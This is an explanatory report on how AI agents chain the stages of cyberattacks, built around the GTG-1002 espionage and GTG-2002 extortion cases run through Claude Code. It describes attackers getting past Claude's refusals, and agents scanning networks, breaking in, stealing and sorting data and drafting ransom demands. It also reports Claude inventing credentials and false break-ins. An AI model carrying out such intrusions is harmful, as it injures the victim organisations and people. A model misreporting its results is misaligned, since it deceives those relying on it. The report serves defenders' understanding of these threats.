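# How AI agents turn multi-step cyberattacks into continuous, low-cost campaigns

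## The stages of a cyberattack and what an AI agent adds

A cyberattack on an organisation usually has several stages. The attacker chooses a target, finds a way into its computer systems, spreads from the first machine or account to others, and then steals data, demands money or causes damage. Security specialists call this sequence the attack chain, or the kill chain. For most of the internet's history, people carried out these stages themselves, using fairly simple programs, and often a different person or group handled each one.

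By 2025, some attackers were using AI agents for part of this work. An AI agent is a language model (the kind of system behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT) that pursues a goal by using software tools, reading the results and choosing its next action. Because it doesn't have to wait for a person between steps, an agent can in principle carry out several stages of an attack in a row. How much this helps an attacker depends on what the stages are and why people kept them separate for so long.

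### One intrusion, step by step

In a hypothetical attack, an intruder wants the customer records of a forty-person company that makes kitchen fittings. The company has a website, a mail service, a system for staff to log in from home, and a server that holds the records.

*Reconnaissance* means gathering information about a target, before or during an intrusion. The intruder uses the company's website and its employees' public profiles to learn who pays the invoices and what software the company runs. Buchanan, Bansemer and colleagues (2020) point out in *Automating Cyber Attacks*, a Georgetown University study, that such research is largely undetectable.

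*Phishing* means tricking someone into giving up access, money or information. For example, an employee in accounts opens what looks like a supplier's invoice, and the file gives an intruder control of her computer.

*Credential stuffing* means trying username and password pairs stolen from one service on other services. It works because people reuse passwords across personal and business accounts, according to *Brute Force*, an entry in the attack catalogue maintained by MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation. The sales manager's password leaked years ago from a travel site and still opens the company's remote login. The method is risky for the intruder because repeated failed logins can lock accounts and attract attention.

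*Vulnerability scanning* is an automated search for machines whose software has known flaws. At the kitchen company, the scan finds a server that nobody has updated for a year. A flaw there might let the intruder in without a password.

*Lateral movement* means going from the first compromised machine or account to others in the same organisation. The accounts employee cannot open the customer records, so the intruder moves through the network to reach the machine or account of someone who can.

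*Exfiltration* is copying data out of the victim's systems. It has become more important in ransomware attacks, in which criminals encrypt a victim's files and demand payment. Europol's *The evolving threat landscape* (2026), the EU police agency's yearly assessment of cybercrime, describes a shift towards threatening to publish the stolen data, because many companies can now recover from losing their files but not from having them leaked.

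Few intruders need all of these steps. Phishing, credential stuffing and the neglected server are alternative ways to get in, and an intruder who fails with one can try another. Of the intrusions that Google's incident-response firm Mandiant investigated in 2025, 32% began with an exploited software flaw and only 6% with email phishing, according to *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026). Intruders also have to repeat some steps, such as looking around each new machine they reach.

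### The kill chain and ATT&CK

Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin (2011), three analysts at the defence company Lockheed Martin, gave the sequence its best-known form in *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense*. They focused on well-funded groups that spend years trying to get into the same few organisations. Antivirus software had by then greatly reduced the danger from self-spreading programs, but it did little against people who worked by hand and adjusted after each failure. They borrowed from American military targeting doctrine, which divides an attack into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. The doctrine describes these steps as a chain because a failure at any one interrupts the whole process.

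Their version for computer intrusions has seven phases:

1. Reconnaissance: the attacker researches and selects targets.
2. Weaponisation: the attacker packs malicious code together with a means of exploiting a flaw.
3. Delivery: the package reaches the victim, for example as an email attachment.
4. Exploitation: the attacker's code runs.
5. Installation: the code establishes a lasting foothold.
6. Command and control: the compromised machine opens a channel to the attacker, who can now work inside the network by hand.
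7. Actions on objectives: the attacker does what he came for, which is usually exfiltration.

In this model, an attacker has to get through every phase, so a defender needs to stop only one. Intruders must also reuse tools and infrastructure to keep costs down, so the traces of one attempt ("indicators" in the paper) help defenders recognise the next. Hutchins and colleagues illustrate this with three attempts by one group over seven months. In December the defenders blocked the delivery and discovered a zero-day, a software flaw that attackers exploit before its vendor knows of it or has a fix. In March the group used the same flaw with a new delivery method, which got past the earlier detection. By June the defenders had protections in place from weaponisation to command and control. At least one defence held each time. Hutchins and colleagues conclude that, contrary to the usual opinion,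 such attackers have no inherent advantage. This conclusion depends on the assumption that changing every phase at once is too expensive for an attacker to do often.

Buchanan and colleagues use the model but find it too linear. *Cybersecurity in practice* (2024) argues that the model's ready-made categories shape what defenders come to see as a threat. In the kitchen company example, the intruder logs in with a reused password and has no malicious package to build or deliver, so the middle stages of the model describe little of the attack.

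MITRE developed ATT&CK because it needed a systematic list of what attackers do. It was staging mock intrusions on its own corporate network to see whether its defenders could spot an attacker who was already inside. *MITRE ATT&CK* (Strom, Applebaum and colleagues, 2018) dates the first version to September 2013 and the first public version, with 96 techniques under 9 tactics, to May 2015. A tactic is the attacker's reason for an action, such as obtaining passwords. A technique is the way of doing it, and sub-techniques describe it in more detail. The entries come mainly from public reports of real incidents. MITRE's *Updates* for October 2026 list 15 tactics, 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques in the part that covers company networks, and the same release added techniques that involve AI. MITRE had added the fifteenth tactic that spring by splitting "Defense Evasion" into two (*Updates*,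 April 2026).

MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions* put the difference from the kill chain in terms of order and detail. The kill chain has ordered phases at a high level. ATT&CK's tactics have no order, and a given intrusion may involve only some of them, because an attacker's aims change along the way. Set against the invented intrusion, the two look like this:

| Step | Kill chain phase | ATT&CK tactic |
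|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Reconnaissance | Reconnaissance |
| Phishing | Delivery | Initial Access |
| Credential stuffing | No clear equivalent | Credential Access |
| Vulnerability scanning | Reconnaissance | Reconnaissance |
| Lateral movement | Actions on objectives | Lateral Movement |
| Exfiltration | Actions on objectives | Exfiltration |

Defenders use ATT&CK to find gaps in what they can detect, though Strom and colleagues warn against treating it as a checklist. Ordinary staff do many of the listed actions every day, such as looking up a computer's network settings.

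### Why the stages were separate jobs

One reason is that writing a convincing email, finding a flaw in a server and judging which documents are valuable require very different skills. In a case that Buchanan and colleagues retell, Chinese hackers had got into networks that held the plans of the C-17, an American military cargo plane. They could not copy everything without raising suspicion, and they did not know which files mattered. So they sent lists of thousands of file names to Su Bin, a Chinese aviation expert living in Canada, who marked the ones worth taking.

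Criminals solved the same problem with a market. Initial access brokers break into organisations and sell the way in. Europol's *Steal, Deal and Repeat* (2025) describes how they rent much of what they need, including infostealers, which are programs that collect saved passwords from infected computers, and networks of hijacked machines that send phishing messages. Ransomware operators run platforms that supply the encrypting software, a site for publishing stolen data and help with the ransom negotiation, while "affiliates" carry out the attacks. Qilin, a dominant ransomware family in 2025, offers affiliates 80 to 85% of each ransom, which Europol ranks among the highest shares in the market. Competition between platforms explains part of the high share, but it also suggests that the skills for hands-on intrusion are scarcer than the software.

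Some closed groups, such as Cl0p and Play, write their own malicious software and carry out their own attacks instead of relying on the criminal market, according to Europol. Their members have probably worked together for years. A single team can therefore carry out every stage of an attack if it has the people to do so. These groups are harder to identify because they leave fewer traces with the criminal services that police seize.

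Where different groups share the work, each handover used to take time, because the broker had to find a buyer and the buyer had to log in and learn his way around the network. Kutscher gives the median time between the first break-in and the handover to a second group as more than eight hours in 2022 and 22 seconds in 2025. Brokers now often install the second group's malicious software during the original infection. Mandiant observes that more of them work directly with the second group and no longer sell access on underground markets. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* reports that this pattern appeared in 9% of Mandiant's investigations in 2025, up from 4% in 2022. The security company Foresite cautions that the 22 seconds run only until the second group has access, which may be well before anyone in it starts work. Kutscher also does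 not regard 2025 as the year in which breaches were the direct result of AI. Criminals removed most of the wait at this handover through ordinary business arrangements that had little to do with AI, and a person still had to make the later decisions inside the network.

### What programs could already do

Attackers automated individual stages of an attack long before language models existed. Free scanners that probe a network for its machines and software have been around since the late 1990s. Buchanan and colleagues note that most devices on the internet now receive such probes constantly. Other tools match a target's apparent weaknesses against thousands of ready-made exploits. Scripts test passwords in bulk. Botnets, large networks of hijacked computers under one controller, flood websites with traffic.

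A few programs ran several stages by themselves. The Morris Worm of 1988 copied itself from machine to machine and disabled more than 2,000 computers in 15 hours. It had no command channel, so its author could not control it, and it apparently did far more damage than he intended. Conficker, a worm that infected millions of computers in 2008, had instructions to contact a criminal website on 1 December. So many machines did so at once that the site collapsed, and nobody used the worm for a meaningful operation again.

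Both worms followed rules written in advance. When such a program meets a situation its author did not foresee, it either stops or carries on regardless. Suppose the kitchen company's login page shows a new message one morning. A password-testing script written for the old page records a failure and goes on to the next name on its list, even if a human could have learned from the message exactly what had changed. The 2015 attack on Ukraine's power grid had the same limit on a larger scale. The attackers had automated some of the reconnaissance, but Buchanan and colleagues report that each substation needed its own human operator to click through the controls, and that the operators seemed to be exploring as they went. When Russian attackers returned a year later, they knew the steps well enough to use a program that could find the circuit breakers and switch them by itself.

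This is why most operations kept a command channel with a person at the other end. Buchanan and colleagues expected that to last until attackers could reliably automate the essential parts. In 2020, they also judged that most attackers had no obvious need for machine learning, because existing tools worked well and the new ones required data and expertise. They said this might change if the techniques became more accessible, which has since happened with language models that take instructions in plain English.

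### Agents, scaffolding and three uses of AI

Li and Zhu (2025), in *Agentic AI for Cyber Resilience*, divide an agent into parts. A language model interprets the situation and plans. A memory stores earlier results and what the agent has learned about its surroundings. Tools, such as a scanner or a program that runs commands, let the agent act on other systems and get results back. A person may set the goal, correct the agent or approve certain steps. The parts work in a loop in which the model picks an action, a tool carries it out, the result goes into memory, and the model uses that result to pick the next action. At the kitchen company's changed login page, the model considers the text of the new message when it picks its next action. The agent may still choose badly, but it does not need a rule written for that page.

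Scaffolding is the code, tools and stored notes around the model that make this loop possible. The same model can answer questions in a chat window or work for hours on a task, depending on the scaffolding.

Attackers use AI in three ways that news reports often fail to distinguish. In the first, a person uses the model as an adviser, asking it how something works or having it write malicious code, and does the rest himself. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) covers 832 accounts that the AI company Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. About 69% of them had used its models to develop tools such as malware, mostly ahead of an attack. Only 6.5% had used them for lateral movement. The sample includes only one company's models and only accounts with enough detail to classify, so the proportions may not hold elsewhere.

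AI can also perform just one stage of an attack. Europol describes fraud centres where voice chatbots call potential victims in very large numbers and pass the promising ones to human operators. The chatbots replace the people who used to make the first calls, and the rest of the scheme stays the same.

An agent can also join the stages of an attack. It uses the results of one stage to decide what to do in the next, so it can move from a scan to a break-in to a search for data without a person carrying the results across. Access to an agent doesn't mean an attacker will use it this way. About 80% of the accounts in the Anthropic study had used Claude Code, a tool built for agents, but most of them still used AI mainly for preparation. The number of techniques an attacker uses doesn't show whether an agent is linking them either. The group behind a 2025 espionage campaign run through Claude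 Code received the study's highest possible risk score with 30 ATT&CK techniques, while several low-risk accounts used more. Guru and colleagues attribute the score to the scaffolding, which let the agent link techniques and make decisions during the operation. The version of ATT&CK they used, from before the 2026 releases, had no entry for this linking, although it covered every technique the group used.

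## How one agent joins the stages

A scan of the kitchen company's network produces a list of machines and the software each one runs. In a traditional intrusion, a person reads that list, notices the server that nobody has updated for a year, works out whether its flaws can be exploited and starts a different tool to get in. The person then has to read that tool's results before the next stage can begin.

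Chaining means that an agent uses the output of one stage as the input to the next, without a person translating it. A person may still approve each step, but approving an agent's proposal takes much less time and skill than reading scan results and writing the proposal.

Ordinary programs can also run in sequence, as long as each one's output has exactly the form the next one expects. When the password-testing script fails because the kitchen company's login page has changed, the next program receives only the failure. An agent can act on the new message and note the change for later stages.

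Legitimate products use agents for the same reason. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* describes a feature that answers complicated questions by searching the web. The company's engineers couldn't plan the searches in advance because each finding changes what to look for next, and an intruder in an unfamiliar network has much the same problem.

### What chaining requires

To chain the stages of an attack, an agent first needs a loop of acting and reading the results, which lets it recover from small failures. Anthropic found that telling an agent when a tool was failing, and letting it adapt, worked surprisingly well. But the loop doesn't guarantee good judgement. Some early versions of Anthropic's research feature kept searching the web for sources that didn't exist.

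The agent also needs tools. Many agents connect to them through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard that gives models a common way to use a browser, a scanner or a database. If a tool's description is misleading, the agent may pick the wrong tool and base later steps on the wrong results.

An agent saves notes to keep its findings from one stage to the next, because a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. In the research feature, the limit was 200,000 tokens (words and word fragments), and the agent saved its plan to memory so that it wouldn't lose the plan when the text exceeded that limit. In an intrusion, the notes might list the machines the agent has found, the passwords that work and the approaches that have failed. Without notes, the agent could lose a password it found early on before reaching the machine that the password opens.

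On larger jobs, a lead agent divides the work among sub-agents. Each sub-agent is a separate run of a model, with its own task and limited space for text. In Anthropic's research feature, the lead agent plans the search, starts three to five sub-agents at once, collects their findings and decides whether it needs more. On the company's internal test, this arrangement did 90.2% better than a single agent. It used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat.

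Dividing the work well was difficult. A sub-agent needs a goal, a format for its answer, guidance on tools and a clear limit to its task. When the lead agent gave only a short instruction to research the semiconductor shortage, one sub-agent looked into the car industry's chip crisis of 2021 while two others duplicated each other's work on current supply chains. Anthropic also found the arrangement less suitable for tasks with many dependencies between agents. In an attack campaign, looking over thirty organisations divides easily among sub-agents, but the steps inside one network depend heavily on each other.

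### The GTG-1002 campaign

The best-known case of chaining in a real attack is an espionage campaign by a group that Anthropic calls GTG-1002. Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September 2025 and that November published a full report, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, and a shorter announcement with the same title.

The group tried to break into about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries. Most attempts failed, but Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions, and The Wall Street Journal's *Chinese Hackers Used Anthropic's AI to Automate Cyberattacks* (2025) puts the number at up to four. Some of these intrusions led to the theft of sensitive information. Anthropic did not name the victims but told the newspaper that the US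 government was not one of them.

Anthropic concluded with high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored the group. Logan Graham, who leads the company's team for testing dangerous AI capabilities, told Congress some of the reasons in December 2025 (House Committee on Homeland Security, *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape*, 2026). The group's infrastructure and choice of targets pointed to China, and its operators kept Chinese working hours, lunch breaks and national holidays. A spokesman for the Chinese embassy in Washington told The Wall Street Journal that tracing cyberattacks is complex and accused the United States of using the subject to smear China.

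The attackers used the Model Context Protocol to connect Claude Code to widely available security tools such as network scanners and password crackers. They wrote few tools of their own and put most of their programming into the scaffolding. In CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, described the scaffolding as the hardest part of the system. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse to help with such attacks, but the attackers got past its refusals.

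In this system, Claude acted as a lead agent that broke an attack into tasks for Claude sub-agents. One might scan for flaws while another checked whether stolen credentials worked. Claude did only part of the work of joining the stages. Ordinary software that people had written beforehand tracked each attack's progress, managed the move from one phase to the next and collected results from different sessions.

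### What passed from phase to phase

Anthropic divides the campaign into six phases:

| Phase | Result for the next phase | What people decided |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Choosing targets | The name or network of a target | Which organisations to attack |
| 2. Reconnaissance | A map of the target's systems and possible weaknesses | Whether to continue, and where |
| 3. Finding and testing flaws | A report on flaws that the agent had confirmed | Whether to break in |
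| 4. Credentials and lateral movement | Working credentials, with a record of what each one opened | Whether to use them, especially on sensitive systems |
| 5. Data collection | Data sorted by its value as intelligence | What to take and keep |
| 6. Documentation | A written record of the intrusion | What to do next with the access |

During reconnaissance, Claude worked on several targets at once, kept separate notes for each, and catalogued hundreds of services. In one of the successful intrusions, it mapped the internal network and identified the databases and other valuable systems. Klein told CyberScoop that Claude then gave the list to a person and did not test the systems until that person had reviewed it.

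In Anthropic's example of the third phase, the agent worked for one to four hours and the operator for two to ten minutes. The agent scanned the target, found a flaw, researched that type of flaw and wrote code to exploit it. It then tested the flaw on the target's system to confirm that the code would work, before the operator had read its report and approved the break-in. Once inside, the agent began listing internal services, so the break-in led straight back to reconnaissance.

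The next phase was also a loop. Claude collected credentials from the systems it had reached, tried them on others and recorded which ones worked where. Each new system could contain more credentials. A person doing this by hand would have to keep updating a growing list of accounts and machines, whereas the agent built that list as it worked. Operators reviewed the credentials and authorised their use.

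Anthropic found that the agent was most autonomous when collecting data. In its example of a database theft, the agent worked for two to six hours and the operator for five to twenty minutes. The agent logged in with stolen credentials, worked out how the database was organised and extracted account details. It created a hidden account for later access, downloaded the results and sorted them by sensitivity and usefulness. The operator approved the final list of data to take only after the agent had done all this, so the operator was mostly deciding what to keep.

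The aviation expert Su Bin did this kind of sorting for the hackers who stole the C-17 plans. Anthropic gives no measure of how well Claude did it.

Claude also wrote notes throughout the campaign on the systems, credentials and data it had found. The notes let operators resume an attack after an interruption or pass it to a colleague. Anthropic has evidence that the group handed its access to other teams once it had collected what it wanted from the first intrusion. An agent had written the briefing for this handover, which otherwise resembled those between criminal groups.

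At its busiest, the system made thousands of requests, often several per second. Anthropic initially reported the rate as thousands per second and corrected it the next day. The company estimated that Claude carried out 80 to 90% of the tactical work, though outside specialists have questioned that estimate.

### Approval and translation

Whether GTG-1002 is an example of chaining depends on what the operators did at the approval points. Anthropic estimates perhaps four to six important decisions per attack. Klein told The Wall Street Journal that the operators mostly told Claude to continue or stop, thanked it for information, or asked whether it was sure about something that looked wrong. These approvals and checks don't require the operator to turn a scan into a plan.

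CyberScoop emphasises the human role in the attack. Anthropic's diagram shows at least four points where a person checked Claude's output or sent Claude back to do more work. Some of this may have involved more than saying yes or no, since an operator who sends work back has to understand what is wrong with it.

The two accounts are compatible. Within a phase, Claude could go from scanning to finding a flaw to writing working code, or from logging in to stealing and sorting records, without a person passing results from one step to the next. Between the main phases, it waited for a person to check the results. The attack therefore ran continuously for hours at a time, but not from beginning to end.

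Nearly all the evidence comes from Anthropic. Jen Easterly, a former director of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, credited the company with disclosing the campaign, but noted that outsiders still did not know how the agent chains operated or how often people had to intervene. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, complained that the report contained no indicators that defenders could use. Klein replied that Anthropic had shared them privately with technology firms and research labs. That may help those organisations defend themselves, but the public still can't check Anthropic's account of how the stages were connected.

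### Invented and overstated findings

Claude made mistakes that could have misled the next phase. According to Anthropic, it often overstated its findings and occasionally made data up, such as by reporting credentials that did not work or presenting publicly available information as an important discovery. Klein also told The Wall Street Journal that Claude sometimes claimed to have got into an internal system when it had not. Anthropic has not published how often each kind of error occurred.

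Some of these errors are easier to catch than others. An invented password fails as soon as the agent tries it, but if the agent labels a public document as secret, the document stays with the valuable material until someone who knows the subject notices that it is worthless.

Errors also matter more in a chain than in a single task, because later steps build on them. If an agent wrongly records a break-in as successful, it may spend its next steps searching a system it never reached and then write a report on the results. Anthropic saw the same problem in its research feature, where one failed step could send agents in a completely different direction.

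The approval points also served as quality control. Graham told the House Committee on Homeland Security that operators had to validate what Claude told them, which took time and limited what the group could do. An operator who approved everything would have saved that time but might have sent the agent after things that did not exist. Anthropic considered Claude's errors an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

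Some later groups had their software do part of the checking. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers activity up to August of that year, describes a Russian-speaking criminal whose system retested its agents' findings before adding them to a report. Retesting can show whether access works, but it is less useful for judging whether a stolen document is important.

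### The extortion case of August 2025

A few months before GTG-1002, Anthropic found a criminal using Claude Code to steal data and demand money for it. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025), published in August, calls this operation GTG-2002. The operation may have affected at least 17 organisations in one month, including government bodies, healthcare providers, emergency services and religious institutions.

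The attacker looked for any organisation that was easy to enter. Claude Code scanned thousands of remote-login systems and sorted the vulnerable ones by country and technology. During the intrusions, it helped identify important servers, collect credentials and move through the networks. When security software detected one of the attacker's tools, Claude produced altered versions. It then extracted and organised the stolen data, which included medical records, bank details and social security numbers.

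In this case Claude also helped with the extortion. It used the victims' stolen financial records to work out how much to demand, and it wrote ransom notes that mentioned exact financial figures, employee numbers and the regulations each victim might have broken. The demands ranged from $75,000 to $500,000 in Bitcoin, and occasionally more, with deadlines of 48 to 72 hours. The attacker threatened to publish the data rather than encrypting files. Anthropic doesn't report how many victims paid.

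The attacker also kept a file of standing instructions that Claude Code read at each session. It set out preferred methods, target priorities and a checklist for new networks, which gave the operation some consistency across victims. The file was only a guide, but Claude still made choices about how to enter a network and which data to take. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025), a summary of the same report, describes some of these choices as both tactical and strategic.

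Anthropic later drew a clear distinction between this extortion case and GTG-1002, the more autonomous espionage campaign. The extortionist started from remote-login systems that were already compromised, and people remained "very much in the loop directing operations". Claude helped during live intrusions at the attacker's direction. The attacker could let Claude choose how to do a task but still decided which task came next. In GTG-1002, an operator entered a target and the scaffolding assigned the tasks that followed, with people returning mainly to review results and approve the next phase.

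The extortionist directed the agent more closely than GTG-1002 did, yet may have affected 17 organisations, while GTG-1002 got into perhaps four. The comparison is rough, because the extortionist could attack any organisation with weak defences, whereas the spies had chosen their targets in advance. Still, it is a reason not to treat autonomy as a measure of harm. Anthropic makes the same point about its 2026 cases, where a person directed every step of the operations behind several of the most serious break-ins.

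### Ordinary techniques in an unusual arrangement

The espionage group GTG-1002 received the highest possible risk score in Guru and colleagues' study of banned accounts. It used 30 ATT&CK techniques, which covered 13 of the 14 tactics in the version of the catalogue the study used. That is well above the median of 16 techniques per account, but dozens of accounts with only a medium risk score used a similar range.

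Graham told the House Committee on Homeland Security that the campaign applied existing techniques at scale and produced no fundamentally new ones. Beaumont made a similar point as a criticism in CyberScoop, noting that defenders already had ways to detect these techniques.

Orchestration is Guru and colleagues' term for how the agent and its scaffolding linked the techniques. Suppose two attackers both scan networks, steal credentials and copy data. The first asks a model for help with each task and carries the results from one to the next himself, while the second has an agent do this. The same techniques would be listed for both, but the second attacker can run more attacks at once and needs to understand less of what happens between tasks.

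The risk score is limited evidence for this explanation because it can't separate the effect of orchestration from the effect of having a capable attacker with important targets. It combines the attacker's threat profile, how much the model contributed to the harm, and the actual or possible impact. A state-sponsored group that broke into government agencies would probably score highly on threat profile and impact even with less automation. The comparison does show that the number of techniques can't account for GTG-1002's position. Across all 832 accounts, that number correlated only weakly with the risk score (0.27, where 1 would be a perfect correlation).

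Later cases are some evidence that the arrangement matters and that others can copy it. By September 2026, Anthropic had seen GTG-1002's way of operating among every class of attacker it investigated, from state espionage groups to individuals. Publicly available frameworks now provide much of the scaffolding that the group had to build itself.

The operators of GTG-10007, one of the later groups, were Chinese speakers who probably lived in Changsha, and two were undergraduates. They targeted about fifty organisations and routinely had a lead agent divide reconnaissance and the work after a break-in among many sub-agents. Their system saved target lists, stolen credentials and standing instructions, so a new session could continue from the last one, and some agents kept working while the operators were away. The operators did some intrusion work by hand, but only against victims inside China.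 Across Anthropic's cases, people still chose most of the targets, reviewed the results and decided how to make money from them.

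## How much of the work people still do

Autonomy is the share and kind of decisions that an agent takes without a person. News reports often reduce it to one figure or one adjective, but an attack involves several kinds of decision, and an agent may take some of them and not others. Four questions help to separate them:

- Who chooses the target?
- Who chooses each action, such as which machine to scan or which password to try?
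- Who approves risky steps, such as a break-in?
- Who turns the result into money, or into whatever else the attacker wants?

Suppose a criminal gives an agent the name of the kitchen company and goes to bed. By morning the agent has broken in and copied the customer records. The break-in was fully autonomous, because the agent chose every action and nobody approved any of them. But the criminal picked the victim and still has to sell the records, which means spending the next week looking for a buyer.

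Real cases are similarly mixed. The GTG-1002 espionage campaign was more autonomous in its individual actions than the extortion case of August 2025, but its operators chose their targets themselves, whereas the extortionist let Claude's scans find them.

People can also make these decisions in advance. An attacker who tells an agent to go after any small manufacturer with an outdated server has chosen the targets by a rule, even if the agent finds the individual companies. An attacker who leaves out the approval step has in effect approved every break-in beforehand. An attack that runs without a person is therefore not necessarily autonomous. Nobody directed the Morris Worm while it spread in 1988, because its author had already made all the decisions and written them into the code.

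### What the 80 to 90% counted

Anthropic estimated that AI did 80 to 90% of what it calls the tactical work in GTG-1002, which it contrasts with the human operators' strategic and supervisory role. It based the estimate on the operation's pace, number of requests and patterns of activity, but didn't publish the calculation or the unit it used.

The human share of the work depends heavily on how it is measured. It would be almost zero by number of requests, since an agent may send thousands while scanning a network before a person approves a single break-in. It would be large by number of important decisions, since the operators made those at the approval points. In Anthropic's examples of a break-in and a database theft, the human share of working time is between 1 and 14%.

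Anthropic also put the human share at 10 to 20% of "total effort", which sounds broader than tactical work. It didn't say whether that figure includes building the scaffolding, where the attackers did most of their programming. If it doesn't, the estimate leaves out human work that made the attacks possible.

At several requests per second, the operation ran too fast for people to have typed each instruction. Anthropic argued that this speed proves the agent was working autonomously, but ordinary scripts also send requests faster than a person can, so speed alone doesn't show that the model was choosing the actions. Anthropic's more specific evidence is that Claude took in far more data than it wrote out as text, which suggests that it was analysing stolen material rather than explaining things to an operator.

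### Objections to the estimate

Some outside specialists thought Anthropic had exaggerated. According to TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked*, some researchers suspected a marketing tactic. The lack of technical detail, which Beaumont and Easterly had also pointed out, made this hard to confirm or rule out.

Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack* contains more detailed objections. Seun Ajao, who teaches data science and AI at Manchester Metropolitan University, found many parts of the account plausible but probably overstated, and noted that state-backed groups have used automation for years. Katerina Mitrokotsa, a cybersecurity professor at the University of St. Gallen, doubted the 90% figure. She called the operation "a hybrid model", in which AI coordinated the work under human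 direction. She thought it is still hard to link complex phases of an attack without a person checking the results, and saw Claude's invented credentials as a sign of this. She also thought that existing tools and scripts could have been similarly efficient.

This disagreement is partly about wording. According to Anthropic's own report, people chose the targets and approved the move from one phase to the next, so "hybrid model" is a fair description of what the company found. AI could still have done a large share of the tactical work as long as the human checks were short, but it is uncertain whether they were. Anthropic's examples give only minutes for review, but Graham told Congress that validating Claude's claims took time and limited what the group could do.

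Mitrokotsa's point about scripts is harder to answer from the published evidence. A script can scan a network or test passwords as fast as an agent, but it can't judge which records in an unfamiliar database have intelligence value or write new code for a flaw it has just found. Anthropic reports that Claude did both. Outsiders don't have the logs they would need to check how well Claude did them or how much the surrounding software contributed.

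Mike Wilkes, an adjunct professor at Columbia University and New York University, told Live Science that the attacks themselves were trivial, but that it was new and alarming that AI had largely coordinated them. He said critics were looking at the wrong thing. His argument holds even if Claude did only half of the tactical work, because it was still passing results between tasks that a person would previously have had to connect.

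The estimate is therefore reasonable evidence that people didn't choose most of the individual actions, but it doesn't measure who controlled the campaign.

### The range of autonomy in 2026

Anthropic's September 2026 report covers a much wider range of cases. In the least automated, attackers used Claude as an engineering assistant to write malware and build phishing tools. In the middle of the range, Claude carried out operations inside victims' networks while a person made each targeting decision. In the most automated, groups of agents attacked several victims at once for hours or days, conducting reconnaissance, breaking in and stealing data with little human input.

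The same attackers can give agents more autonomy in some tasks than in others, so a single label for a whole group can be misleading. Anthropic uses GTG-20006, a Russian espionage group that targeted mainly Ukrainian and European organisations, as its example of a person choosing each target. But the group also had scheduled jobs that renewed stolen access and copied files from victims' cloud storage with no human involvement. In its phishing operations, the operator mainly revised the agents' instructions.

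Anthropic's examples from the high end include affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective known for stealing data and demanding payment. An affiliate might give an agent a general goal, such as using a stolen credential to find valuable data, and leave it to examine the network, write its own scripts and keep trying until it finished. Agents did nearly all the work in one theft, which took about 34 hours and covered the cloud accounts of more than 40 organisations. Anthropic found that the operators often didn't understand the systems they were robbing. Such operators can check whether an agent has brought back any data, but they are less able to tell whether it missed something or misunderstood what it found.

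GTG-20006's scheduled jobs ran inside accounts the group had already compromised. The Changsha group, GTG-10007, also had thirteen agents running unattended on a schedule, but they gathered openly available material, including American military contract postings. Neither case is good evidence that an agent can carry out an entire break-in on its own.

One of Anthropic's two caveats about the trend towards autonomy is that people still made the decisions that mattered most to them, including those about targets and money. GTG-50020, the Russian-speaking criminal whose system retested its agents' findings, is a good example because Anthropic places some of his work at the autonomous end of the range. His agents looked for flaws in live systems and exploited them without supervision. In a later campaign, he attacked about thirty AI companies in roughly four days. He chose the goal himself, which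 was to gain access to an unreleased Claude model, and every attempt failed. After stealing data from another victim, he also decided to seek between $1.5 million and $2.5 million for it, through extortion or a sale.

Anthropic can only see how attackers use Claude, so it probably has an incomplete view of the financial side of their attacks. Attackers may negotiate, sell data and launder payments elsewhere, by hand or with other software. For example, one ShinyHunters affiliate ran an automated online shop for stolen payment cards. A person had set up the shop and stood to profit from it, but may not have had to handle each sale.

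More autonomous attacks aren't necessarily more harmful. A person directed every step of several of the most serious breaches. Anthropic doesn't list these breaches, but it describes how one group, GTG-20006, stole more than 300,000 national identity records from a government technology authority in North Africa while people were still choosing the victims. Autonomy lets an attacker do more at once with less labour, but how serious a breach is also depends on whose systems the attacker gets into and what is stored there.

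Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable and new, and warns that they aren't typical misuse. They show which levels of autonomy attackers have reached, but not how often.

An attack that began on 25 September 2026 involved even less human work once it had started. *Powerful new AI models are behind a growing wave of cyber attacks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that a hacker set agents to work on more than 1,200 websites and did nothing further while they tried to break in over the following weeks. The agents breached about 100 companies, including the farm-equipment maker Deere. Security researchers discovered the campaign, and Reuters first reported it. The campaign weakens the objection that agents need a person to check each stage of a break-in, though it doesn't confirm Anthropic's percentage for GTG-1002.

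### exploit_agent

In November 2026, a short Google statement titled "The era of autonomous attacks has arrived" (2026) reported a system that could find and exploit flaws with no person involved. The *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), a quarterly report from Google's Threat Intelligence Group, describes how the system, known as exploit_agent, used several AI agents to turn newly released security updates for popular web software into attacks on sites that hadn't installed them.

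Google's evidence came from a server that the operators had left exposed to the internet. According to Markovic (2026), in *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits*, the server held the system itself, data stolen from victims and separate scripts for other parts of an intrusion. The stolen data suggested that the operators were interested in French media, entertainment and education websites. Google described the operators as Russian-speaking because of comments in the system's files, but didn't attribute the operation to a named group or a state.

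The server is strong evidence that someone had built the system and that its operators had real victims, but weaker evidence of how well the system worked. Matthews (2026) notes in *Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'* that Google didn't disclose how many organisations the operators had successfully attacked with it. A comment in the files also called the system a "pilot", so the operators may still have been trying it out.

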